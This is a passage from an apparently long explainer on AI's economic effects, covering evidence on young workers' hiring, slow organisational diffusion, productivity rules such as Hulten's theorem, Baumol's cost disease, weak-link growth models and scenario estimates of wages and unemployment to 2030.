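However, Tucker found that hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release, which makes AI a less convincing cause. The first version made frequent mistakes and could not work through a project on its own, so few firms could have replaced a junior employee with it within weeks. Some may have stopped hiring because they expected better AI soon. But interest rates had risen sharply in 2022, and firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic were cutting back. Tucker estimates that changes in interest-rate policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative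 decline in young workers' employment, but finds no evidence that they explain the rapid drop in hiring.

Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes the same problem with timing in work by Iscenko and Millet, who found that job advertisements in exposed occupations began to decline in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the gap for young workers kept growing long after interest rates peaked. *How Much Labour Displacement* (2026) cites a follow-up in which they found that, once they adjusted for changes at each firm, the decline became statistically visible only in 2024, which fits AI better as an explanation.

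A weak job market could produce the same pattern without AI. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) compared young and older workers, in more and less exposed jobs, before and after generative AI spread. It found that young workers' employment in exposed jobs had fallen by about 16% relative to the other groups. But similar declines had followed earlier recessions, before generative AI existed. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over the past three years not only among young graduates but also among young people without degrees, many of whom do work that AI can't do.

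Studies comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't also conflict. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews evidence on both sides. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that US firms adopting AI hired fewer junior workers relative to senior ones, while Humlum and Vestergaard found that AI adoption was not the main cause of declining early-career employment in Denmark. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, so the adopters may have been planning to change their hiring anyway.

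If AI were shutting young people out of work, we might expect more of them to be unemployed. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found that unemployment among recent graduates was no higher than usual for the season in the summer of 2026, when a new class was searching for jobs. This was true even when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking. Massenkoff and McCrory also found no clear rise in unemployment among workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

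These results don't rule out the decline in hiring that the payroll records show. Someone who can't get a job as a programmer may take one in a restaurant or go back to university, and neither choice makes them unemployed. The San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* attributes the decline mainly to fewer people moving straight from outside the workforce into a job. Massenkoff and McCrory likewise found that young people started jobs in highly exposed occupations at a rate 14% lower than in 2022, though this result was barely statistically significant.

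The lack of a clear effect on unemployment is weaker evidence than it sounds. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that the smallest difference in unemployment they could detect between the most exposed quarter of workers and those with no exposure is about one percentage point. A quarter of the US workforce is about 40 million people, so AI could have put nearly 400,000 of them out of work without producing a clear signal.

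Some evidence suggests that AI has created jobs. Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung* describes research by Johnston and Makridis, who compared local industries across US states. Output was about 7% higher and employment about 4% higher where exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher. Firms in those industries seem to have used AI to expand. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) found in *Rethinking Automation Risk* that employment and wages also grew between 2019 and 2024 in occupations where AI is most applicable, although only the last two of those years followed ChatGPT's release.

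Researchers disagree about pay as well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms had adjusted by changing headcount, with little effect on base pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the investment firm Apollo, found that real wage growth was 6.7% lower in exposed occupations after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. It found the largest declines among low-paid service workers and none among top earners, which is odd because exposed workers earn more on average. I would give more weight to the payroll evidence from Brynjolfsson and colleagues.

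AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some exposed occupations, but nobody has separated its effect from the effects of interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom.

### Firms need time to reorganise

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades (*AI as Normal Technology*, 2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, individuals' adoption of those products, and diffusion, when organisations and laws change to make good use of them. A hospital, for example, can't retrain its staff and rewrite its procedures every few months, even if a company can release better models that often.

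When American factories first bought electric motors, many used one large motor to turn the shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned before. The large gains came decades later, after owners gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines to suit the flow of work. Many offices that use AI are still at the earlier stage. An insurance company can use a model to summarise claims in seconds, but customers won't get their money sooner if each summary still waits a week for the same committee to review it.

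Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate when its developer tested it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. Hospitals that have had this experience will reasonably test the next tool for longer.

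The large gap between the tasks models could speed up and the tasks people use them for supports this account, as does the difference between computing firms and other businesses. People have started using AI much faster than they started using electricity, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most of this use is shallow. They cite a 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

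How much the need to reorganise offices delays the use of AI depends on the kind of AI that firms can buy. If developers built a drop-in remote worker, an AI that could do a remote employee's job without the firm changing how it works, much of this delay would disappear, though regulation and customers' habits would still slow its use.

### The systems can't yet do whole jobs

Perhaps firms have changed little because the AI they could buy was not good enough. The best agent of October 2025 failed nearly every project in the Remote Labor Index, so firms could not have replaced a designer with it, however they reorganised. By July 2026 the best model still failed most of the projects. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whom Fairlie and Wu quote, argued that until December 2025 AI was "not actually good enough" to do any of the jobs firms were cutting, and that firms were using it as an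 excuse for the cuts.

AI companies are good evidence for this explanation. OpenAI has early access to its own models, employees who know how to use them, and strong reasons to reorganise around them. Yet agents there still fail more than half of the research tasks that would take a person a few hours.

Most of the economic data also reflect older AI. Tucker's employment data end in mid-2025 and Brynjolfsson and colleagues' end in June 2026, both before GPT-6 Astra came out. Today's models may already be having effects that nobody has measured. But this explanation can't be tested if its supporters can always blame weak results on a missing ability. They should say in advance which ability they think is missing, such as catching one's own errors, and how they expect employment to change once models have it.

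### The gains escape the statistics

Gross domestic product (GDP) mostly counts things people pay for. If a tenant uses a free chatbot to write a letter to her landlord instead of paying a lawyer $200, she is better off, but GDP falls by $200. Economists use the term "consumer surplus" for the difference between what something is worth to people and what they pay for it.

*AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), by Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, estimates the consumer surplus from generative AI by asking Americans how much they would have to be paid to give it up for a month. The average was $98. Multiplying by 82 million users and 12 months gives about $97 billion a year, or about a third of 1% of US GDP. Even if the surplus has grown fivefold since then, it would be less than 2% of GDP, which is too small to be an economic transformation.

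Workers may also keep some of the gains as free time. An employee who finishes a report by noon and doesn't tell her manager gets a free afternoon, while her employer still records eight hours of work and one report. Firms also spend many hours training staff and redesigning their work before they benefit from AI. Statistics include those hours but largely omit the value of what the firm has built, so measured productivity can look worse at first. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe this pattern in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021).

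Gains from AI that statistics miss can explain weak productivity figures but not stable employment, because jobs are much easier to count than the value of a chatbot's advice. If AI had replaced a tenth of accountants, payroll records would show it even if no statistic captured the benefits to their clients.

I think AI changed the economy so little up to 2025 mostly because its abilities were limited. Even an ideally organised firm could not have handed many whole jobs to the models of that time. Firms' need to reorganise has probably become a more important obstacle in 2026, and it will matter more as models improve, until a system can fit into existing jobs as easily as a new employee.

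### What would tell the explanations apart?

The table gives my view of what each explanation implies for 2027 and 2028.

| Explanation | Use of AI | Measured productivity | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms need time to reorganise | Deepens steadily, fastest in new firms | Rises gradually, with large differences between firms | Hiring slows in some occupations, with few mass layoffs |
| AI can't yet do whole jobs | Spreads widely but stays limited to single tasks until models improve | Stays near its long-run average, then jumps if models gain the missing abilities | Changes little, then quickly in the affected occupations |
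| The gains escape the statistics | Grows quickly, including at home | Stays near its long-run average while people value AI more and more | Changes little |

New firms offer one of the best tests of whether reorganisation is the main obstacle, because they have no old organisation to change. If it is, a law firm founded in 2027 should need far fewer lawyers than an established rival to serve the same number of clients. If it still needs nearly as many, AI probably lacks something that lawyers' work requires. The comparison would have to include start-ups that failed, since the successful ones may just have had better founders.

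Economists could also track output after a major model release. Firms can switch models in a day but need more than a month to redesign their departments, so a sudden gain in output would suggest that the models' ability had been the constraint. If output instead grew slowly over the following years, without much better models, that would suggest the constraint had been the time firms need to reorganise. Anthropic could apply the same test to Claude's coverage of computer work, by checking whether it rises from 33% suddenly after a release or gradually between releases.

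Researchers could look for gains that economic statistics miss by asking the same people every year how much money they would accept to give up AI, and by measuring how many of their paid hours employees spend working. If AI were saving employees a lot of time without raising their output, they would report more free time during paid hours.

It will take several years of productivity data, not one strong quarter, to settle much about how quickly AI will affect the economy. Annual productivity growth in the US averaged close to 3% from 1995 to 2004, when firms were learning to use computers and the internet. Two years of growth above that rate would be hard to reconcile with the view that AI's effects will take decades, unless something else, such as recovery from a recession, explained it.

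For employment, the most useful sign of AI's effect would be a gap that spreads from new graduates to experienced workers, whose accumulated knowledge is supposed to protect them. If interest rates fall and young people's hiring recovers, AI was probably a smaller cause than it looked. Layoffs may show up first in claims for unemployment benefits, which the *California AI-Unemployment Tracker* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) now follows. But graduates who have never had a job usually can't claim those benefits, so the tracker will miss many of the people who seem to have been affected most so far.

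## Why would output grow less than AI's abilities?

Suppose it takes 40 hours of an architect's time and 360 hours of building work to renovate a flat. If an AI did all the architect's work instantly and for free, each flat would need 360 hours of labour instead of 400, so the same people could renovate 11% more flats if the architects switched to building work. If the architects couldn't do that work, and the builders were already busy, they would renovate no more flats than before.

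A whole economy's output can also grow less than AI's abilities, even after its firms have reorganised around AI. However fast AI becomes at some tasks, output still depends on the tasks it doesn't speed up.

### A rule for small changes

For small improvements, economists multiply two numbers:

gain in productivity ≈ share of total costs that goes on the affected tasks × proportional saving on those tasks

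If firms spend 2% of their costs on translation and AI makes translation 30% cheaper, total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) rises by about 0.6%. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) used a version of this rule known as Hulten's theorem to estimate how AI would affect the US economy.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, first published his estimate in 2024. He expected AI to affect 4.6% of tasks within ten years and to cut their cost by about 14%:

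0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

That is a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade, or about 0.06% a year. The 4.6% combined two older findings, that AI could help with about a fifth of work and that firms would find it worth automating about 23% of that fifth within ten years. The estimate of the saving came from experiments with early AI assistants.

Later evidence has made both inputs out of date, at least for office work. In Anthropic's usage data, Claude alone already covers about a third of the work in computer and mathematical occupations, so 4.6% looks low as a ten-year total for the economy. As for the saving, by the GDPval arithmetic, delegating office tasks to GPT-5 saved about 11% of a professional's time after allowing for checking, while GPT-5.2 Pro would have saved about 44%. If AI cut costs by 30% on a quarter of all tasks, the same rule would give a gain of 7.5% over ten years,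 more than ten times Acemoglu's figure.

In Fortune's *MIT economist markets overestimated AI driven productivity gains* (2024), Acemoglu admitted that models might soon do much more than 4.6% of tasks. He has barely changed his estimate since. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* that Acemoglu now expects a gain of about 0.55%, with firms profitably automating about 5% of tasks. He argues that most studies of AI's benefits cover easy, well-defined tasks, which are not typical of the economy. He has a point, since models do much better on GDPval than on whole freelance projects, but a model doesn't have to do whole projects to affect more than 5% of tasks.

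Anthropic, which sells AI, applied the same rule to its own data and estimated 1.8 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, or 0.7 to 1.2 points after adjustments. *AI Economics* (2026) compares the two calculations. Even Anthropic's lowest figure is about ten times Acemoglu's, so most of the disagreement is about the inputs.

Some critics think the rule, as Acemoglu applied it, misses the most important gains. Noahpinion's *What if everyone is wrong about what AI does?* objects that he left out improvements to work that machines already do, as well as new tasks that AI could create for people. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* says he also left out gains in research, where greater use of computing might double productivity growth. The rule could still account for improved machines by counting the tasks they do, but it can't predict what people will invent.

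### What happens when AI improves a lot?

The rule for small changes treats the cost share of the affected tasks as fixed. To see what a large improvement does, divide the economy into two kinds of work. Let A be the amount of work done on tasks that AI takes over, and H the amount done on tasks that people keep. Economists often combine them like this:

Y = [w·A^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−w)·H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

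Y is output, w is the weight of the automated tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of the other. If σ is 0.5 and human work becomes 10% more expensive relative to AI work, firms shift the ratio between them by only about 5%. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (0.5/A + 0.5/H)

When A and H both equal 1, output is also 1. If AI does ten times as much work on its tasks, output rises to 1.82. If it does a hundred times as much, output rises to 1.98. Even with an infinite amount of AI work, output only doubles, because the economy still needs the other half of the work and people do no more of it than before.

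Retraining the people who used to do the automated tasks could affect output as well as wages. In this example they are half the workforce, so if they all moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, H would double and the limit on output would rise from 2 to 4. If only half of them could move, the limit would be 3.

The limit rises much faster when AI takes over more kinds of work. The table uses the same elasticity and shows output as a multiple of its starting level.

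| Share of tasks AI takes over | AI does 10 times as much work | AI does unlimited work | Unlimited AI work, and everyone moves to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.82 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 9.17 | 100 | 10,000 |

If AI takes over a share s of tasks, output can grow by a factor of at most 1/(1 − s) when nobody changes jobs, and at most 1/(1 − s)² when everyone AI replaces moves to the remaining tasks. At s = 0.99, the second limit is 10,000. Values that large are not forecasts, because the economy would run short of something else, such as energy or land, long before it grew that much.

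Improving AI raises output most once AI can do nearly every task. If AI does half the tasks, going from ten times as much work to an unlimited amount raises output by only 10%. If it does 99% of them, the same improvement multiplies output by about 11.

### Baumol's cost disease

A string quartet by Mozart takes four players and about half an hour, as it did in the 1780s. Factory workers produce far more per hour than they did then, and their wages have risen accordingly. Musicians' pay has to rise too, or fewer people would become musicians, and that makes concert tickets more expensive. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol used this kind of reasoning to explain why slowly improving sectors take up a growing share of spending, which economists call Baumol's cost disease.

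Output would grow less than AI's abilities if people want both the products that become cheaper and the products that don't. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* cites work by Eric Helland and Alex Tabarrok on why televisions and food became cheaper while education and healthcare became more expensive. A family that saves money on televisions can't replace a teacher with another television, so it spends much of the saving on school fees.

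In the worked example, automated tasks at first account for half of all spending. After AI does ten times as much work, they account for only 9%. Making AI 1% more productive raises output by 0.5% at the start, but by only 0.09% after this change. The rule for small changes works only if economists keep updating the cost share as AI improves.

Computing power has already grown far more than productivity. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who says an ordinary desk now holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, though nobody is 100 million times more productive. According to Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, the share of US business income that goes to computers and other information technology rose to about 4.3%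 during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Over the same period, firms' use of computing has grown vastly.

"Cost disease" is a misleading name, because the effect comes from getting richer. Coey (2025) argues that it can hold down overall growth even while AI transforms large parts of the economy and greatly raises living standards. Output doubles in the worked example, which would be an enormous improvement, though far less than the thousandfold increase someone might have expected.

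### Growth with weak links

In 1986 a rubber seal called an O-ring failed and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, though the rest of the shuttle was among the most advanced machinery in the world. Economists call tasks like making that seal "weak links" because they limit the value of everything else. Weak-link models of growth apply this idea to an economy in which machines take over more tasks every year.

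Aghion, Jones and Jones argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth is limited mainly by what is "essential and yet hard to improve". They describe an economy that automates a constant fraction of its remaining human tasks each year. It gets ever closer to full automation, yet it grows at a steady rate and workers still earn about two-thirds of its income. Newly automated tasks raise the share of income that goes to the owners of machines, but the tasks already automated keep getting cheaper, which lowers that share, and in this example the two effects balance. People end up doing a few tasks that are very valuable because everything else depends on them.

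If investment in machines keeps pace, long-run growth in output per person in a model of this kind is roughly

g = h + x/(1 − σ)

where h is how fast people improve at the tasks they keep, and x is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With σ at 0.5 and no improvement by people, automating 1% of the remaining tasks a year gives 2% growth. How good the machines become at tasks they already do doesn't appear in the formula, except that better machines may take over the next task sooner.

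Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti looked for this pattern in US history. They estimate that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, the US would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth from 1950 to 2023. They rightly call the key measurement behind this "heroic", because they had ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and estimate how much of each was automated in different years. When they halve ChatGPT's estimate of the speed of automation, their lower bound on how much faster machines improved than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The direction of their result is believable, but the 87% could be far off.

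Jones and Tonetti also calculate how much unlimited automation of part of today's economy would raise output, using an elasticity of 0.3. Software makes up about 2% of US output, and producing unlimited amounts of it would raise total output by less than 2%. If AI did all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, with infinite productivity, output would rise by only 18%.

The 18% figure assumes that nothing else changes, so the people AI replaces don't add to output elsewhere. If they moved to the remaining tasks and were as useful as the workers and machines already doing them, the same formula would give a gain of nearly 80%. The real figure would probably fall between the two, since some accountants could retrain as electricians but many could not.

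For the longer run, Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation speeds up the discovery of new ideas, and new ideas speed up automation. If machines keep improving at the rate typical of US business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so this result mainly shows that the model stops being useful before then.

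Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that even the faster simulation is too slow and predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. If the elasticity is 0.3 and people improve by 0.5% a year, the growth formula implies that machines would have to take over about a fifth of the remaining human tasks every year. Jones and Tonetti's starting rates of automation are 1.7% a year for business as a whole and 4% for computers. The 30% forecast therefore implies that automation across the whole economy will soon be about five times as fast as it has been in the computer industry, which isn't impossible but would require advances beyond better chatbots.

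### Could the economy get around its bottlenecks?

The elasticity of substitution is the least well-supported number in these models. Economists estimate it from fairly small changes, such as how firms respond when wages rise faster than the price of machines, and nobody has observed an economy in which half of all labour became almost free. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many such studies, whose estimates average 0.3, and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. These estimates measure substitution between labour and capital, which should be easier than substitution between tasks because firms can change which tasks they automate.

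Small differences in this elasticity have large effects on output. If AI did a third of the economy's work with infinite productivity and nobody changed jobs, output would rise by 18% at an elasticity of 0.3, by 50% at 0.5 and by 238% at 0.75. At 1, output would have no limit. The falling income share of computers is the best evidence that the elasticity stays low even when a price collapses. But this evidence may not apply as well to AI, which may be able to learn the next office task in a way that a 1995 computer couldn't.

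Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that the models' other parameters may also change, because they come from a period before AI could help much with research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation, including automation of research, advances fast enough.

Firms also have strong reasons to work around bottlenecks, because anyone who finds a way to do without the most expensive task in making a product can make a lot of money. Musicians still take as long to play a Mozart quartet as they ever did, but recording lets four of them entertain millions of people. Most listeners accepted recordings, though they are not the same as a concert. A builder could assemble bathrooms in a factory, where robots work well, and leave only the plumbing connections to people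 on site.

Coey points out that Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out this kind of targeted innovation, since new ideas in the model improve machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Bryant Xia, comes closer to including it, with machines that improve by learning from data. When tasks are poor substitutes, firms put more machines to work on the tasks with the least data, because those tasks hold back the rest. Automation then spreads quickly enough to outweigh the cost disease. This works only where machines can do a task badly at first and improve with practice. An AI can learn to install bathrooms that way, but more data would not let it sign a permit that the law requires a person to sign.

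AI can also help people with the tasks they still do. In the worked example, output is 1.82 when AI does ten times as much work as at the start. If AI also made people 20% more productive at their remaining tasks, output would rise to 2.14, more than unlimited AI work on the automated tasks alone could produce. A tablet that shows an electrician where the old wires run might therefore add more to output than another tenfold improvement in writing code.

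Only some of the tasks people do are bottlenecks. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) uses the economist Pascual Restrepo's strict definition, under which a task is a bottleneck if the economy can't grow without limit unless people or machines do ever more of it, or each extra unit of it becomes ever more valuable. Electrical wiring might meet that test, but live theatre almost certainly doesn't, because a shortage of actors wouldn't delay a power station. Weak-link models usually treat every task as essential, so they probably exaggerate how much the work that people keep for its own sake would slow the rest of the economy.

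Robots could remove the biggest bottleneck, which is physical work. Suppose cognitive work is a third of the economy, AI does an unlimited amount of it, and the elasticity of substitution between it and other work is 0.5. If nobody changes jobs, output can rise to at most 1.5 times its starting level. If robots did an unlimited amount of another third, the limit would double to 3. But the robots have to be built, and there are still very few humanoids. Even if a more capable AI could design a better robot in an afternoon, the factories to make it could take years to build.

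These replies make the slowest forecasts hard to accept, because firms will find ways around some weak links and past rates of automation are only a rough guide to future ones. But most of the replies depend on machines becoming able to do more tasks, so they don't refute the central argument that AI raises output much more by doing new kinds of work than by getting better at work it already does.

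### The last tasks may matter most

If nobody changes jobs and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, the limit on output rises by only 11% when AI takes over the first 10% of tasks, but doubles when AI goes from 80% of tasks to 90%. The last tasks could be no harder or more skilled than the first ones. Automating them raises the limit more because fewer other tasks are left to constrain output.

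Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) finds a similar trade-off between how many tasks AI can do and how well it does them. To speed up research tenfold, machines would have to become about 100 times as productive if AI took over 60% of the work that human researchers do now, but only about ten times as productive if it took over 80%.

A drop-in remote worker would cover most of the cognitive third of the economy but little of the rest. Even if it worked instantly and for free, output would rise by 18% to 125% in total, depending on the elasticity and on how many people could move to other work. Spread over 20 years, that would add 0.8% to 4.1% to growth each year. The upper figure would be faster than any growth a rich country has sustained in modern times, but the extra growth would fade once firms had automated the cognitive work, unless AI or robots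 then took over other work.

An intermediate superintelligence would be only modestly better than the drop-in worker at office work, and that improvement would hardly raise output. But it might raise output a great deal by doing things the drop-in worker can't, such as running a building site, winning the trust of a planning committee or designing robots that a factory could make cheaply. An investor who wants to know when growth will accelerate would therefore learn more from the list of tasks that firms still can't hand over to AI than from the best scores on mathematics tests.

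Early growth rates are a poor guide to later ones. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, growth looks the same for the next 75 years whether the economy will eventually automate every task or 3% of tasks will always need people. After that, growth explodes in the first case and falls to about 0.5% a year in the second. Slow growth in 2030 would therefore be good evidence that important tasks still needed people, but poor evidence about what would happen once machines could do them.

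Weak links don't delay harm in the same way. Charles Jones warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that they may even bring it forward, because breaking one link can be enough to break a chain. An AI that is superhuman only at software would add little to output, since people would still have to do everything else, but someone could use it to hack the financial system.

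## What could happen to jobs and wages?

People whose work AI doesn't automate could earn more because of it. If AI made architects' drawings almost free, more owners would renovate their flats and builders could charge more. Architects might have to accept lower pay or retrain, and some would be out of work in the meantime. Workers as a whole could gain or lose, depending on how fast this happened and who owned the AI.

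### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) estimates these effects for the US economy up to 2030. Anthropic's institute published the paper, and its co-author Charles Jones did much of the work on weak links. The paper assigns no probabilities to its scenarios, which show what would follow from different assumptions about AI.

They divide workers into two groups. Knowledge workers, meaning managers, professionals, and sales and office staff, hold about 62% of jobs. Everyone else, from electricians to cooks, does work that AI doesn't affect directly. The authors then choose how much of the economy's human work AI could affect, how often people use it for that work, how much more productive it makes them, how often it replaces workers instead of helping them, and how many new tasks it creates for people.

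| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all human work that AI could affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of that work people use AI for | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of work done with AI, which is 4% in the modest scenario, 12% in the substantial one and 30% in the extreme one. The paper's estimate for mid-2026 is 1.4%, so the share would have to grow about threefold, ninefold or 21-fold in three and a half years to reach these levels. The 1.4% is probably too low, because it relies partly on Massenkoff and McCrory's Claude data, which understate how much people use AI.

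The paper's results for the start of 2030 are:

| Result | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Knowledge workers' wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' wage, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
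| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, knowledge workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The paper also surveyed 10,980 US adults about what they expected from AI and ran their answers through the model. The typical respondent's answers imply a GDP gain of 8.6%, close to the substantial scenario. Opinions varied widely, with about 30% expecting AI to save no time on tasks that suit it and 49% expecting it to save at least half the time.

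### From the assumptions to output, pay and unemployment

In the substantial scenario, people do 12% of all human work with AI, and AI cuts the cost of that work by 0.45 on a logarithmic scale. Labour accounts for 60% of the economy's costs, so the usual rule for small changes gives

0.60 × 0.12 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032

or a productivity gain of about 3%. GDP rises by more than that because AI makes investment more profitable. Firms build more data centres and buy more equipment, and the country ends up with about 14% more capital than it would have had without AI.

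Workers and owners of capital share the gain. If investors supplied all this capital without demanding a higher return, the average wage would rise by 5.6%. Korinek and colleagues assume that capital becomes somewhat scarce, so its owners earn more and the average wage rises by only 2.1%.

Automation also moves income from workers to owners. If a firm pays people $100 for a piece of work and finds an AI that does it for $95, the economy saves $5, but workers lose $100 of pay, and $95 goes to whoever owns the AI and the computers it runs on. Economists call this "so-so" automation. Total pay can fall even when the savings are much larger. In a variant that combines the substantial scenario's productivity gain with the extreme scenario's assumptions about automation, new tasks and job searches, and also makes capital harder to supply, GDP rises by 7.2% while total pay falls. Keeping knowledge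 workers' income at what it would have been without AI would then take 84% of the economy's gain.

Unemployment rises because pay adjusts slowly and people find it hard to change occupation. When firms need fewer knowledge workers, full employment would require a large pay cut. Half of the remaining gap between current pay and that lower level is assumed to close each year, and in the meantime firms lay people off. Those people can look for other work, but in the extreme scenario an accountant's search for an electrician's job counts for only 4% as much as an electrician's, compared with 17% in normal times.

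The paper's figures imply that in the extreme scenario, the US loses about 13 knowledge jobs by 2030 for every 100 people in the workforce. Other occupations add only about five, so eight more people in every 100 are unemployed. The unemployment rate would reach 11.9%, higher than its peak after the 2008 financial crisis.

Total pay in that scenario is almost the same as it would have been without AI, while income from capital is 81% higher. A transfer to knowledge workers of about 9% of GDP, roughly what the US spends on Social Security and Medicare together, would restore their lost income and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off. But a government would have to enact it, and no country has ever made transfers of that size in response to a new technology.

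How quickly pay adjusts would affect whether losses are spread across knowledge workers or fall mainly on those who lose their jobs. If pay adjusted at once in the extreme scenario, knowledge workers would earn 42% less than without AI, but only 2.6% of them would be unemployed. If pay hardly adjusted, 24% would be unemployed, and those who kept their jobs would earn slightly more than without AI. Low unemployment in 2030 would therefore not be enough to show that knowledge workers were doing well.

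### What the model leaves out

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide to the scenarios for general readers, says that none of them includes highly capable robots. The 34% pay gain for other workers depends on their absence. Builders earn more in the extreme scenario because AI increases the demand for building but can't build. If robots could do the work too, builders would compete with both robots and former office workers.

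The model also leaves out recessions and government responses. People who lose their jobs spend less, which can put shop assistants and cooks out of work too, so unemployment could go higher than in the model. Governments could offset some of the lost spending by supporting incomes, or slow the job losses by restricting how firms use AI.

Individual workers would probably lose more than the averages suggest. In the model, an accountant who becomes an electrician immediately earns as much as everyone else in the second group. In past layoffs, people who found new jobs typically earned 10% to 20% less than before, and those who changed occupation lost the most.

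Some economists who reviewed the work for Anthropic doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. Whether they shrink depends on how much more of an occupation's work people buy when it gets cheaper. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 10% fall in the cost of a task leads people to buy only about 5% more of it, so the task needs fewer workers. But if halving the price of software led firms to order three times as much, they might need more programmers, as long as people still did a good part of the work.

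Other reviewers thought the paper underestimates how much AI could speed up technological progress. Even in the extreme scenario, faster research adds only 0.6% to the stock of ideas by 2030. The model leaves out the feedback in which AI research produces better AI, except as reflected in the AI abilities assumed at the start. This omission matters less for the 2030 results, because anyone who expects such feedback can choose more extreme assumptions.

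### Could office workers move to physical jobs?

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025), a Brookings Institution paper by an AI researcher and an economist, looks further ahead, to a time when AI can do all the work people can do remotely. Kording and Marinescu call such work "intelligence work" and all other work "physical work". Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical because they require someone to be there, however much thinking they involve.

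As in the weak-link models, extra intelligence is worth less and less when the physical side of the economy doesn't grow. As AI takes over intelligence work, people move into physical jobs. Cheaper intelligence makes physical workers more valuable, which pushes their pay up, but more people compete for those jobs, which pushes it down.

In the authors' main version of the model, their equations reduce to a simple rule:

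new wage ÷ old wage = (growth in output ÷ growth in the physical workforce)^(1/0.6)

Growth here means the new level divided by the old one, and 0.6 is the elasticity of substitution between physical and intelligence work. If automation raises output by 10% while physical work's share of jobs rises from 30% to 32%, the wage rises by about 5%. If the share rises to 36% instead, the wage falls by about 14%.

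One paper finds that wages first rise with automation and then fall. At first, AI raises output a lot and few people have to move to other work. Later, most office workers are looking for physical jobs at the same time, and further automation adds too little output to offset the effect on wages. Pay could therefore rise for years just before falling steeply.

This is a warning about what could happen, not a forecast. Kording and Marinescu chose two of their numbers to illustrate a rise and fall in wages. When they give physical work more weight in the economy, wages rise all the way to full automation of intelligence work. Their main version also holds computing power fixed. If computing power doubles every six months instead, wages rise quickly and then level off.

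Investment in physical equipment also helps workers, because a building site with twice as many cranes needs more people to operate them. Doubling the amount of physical capital in an economic model made wages rise higher before they fell.

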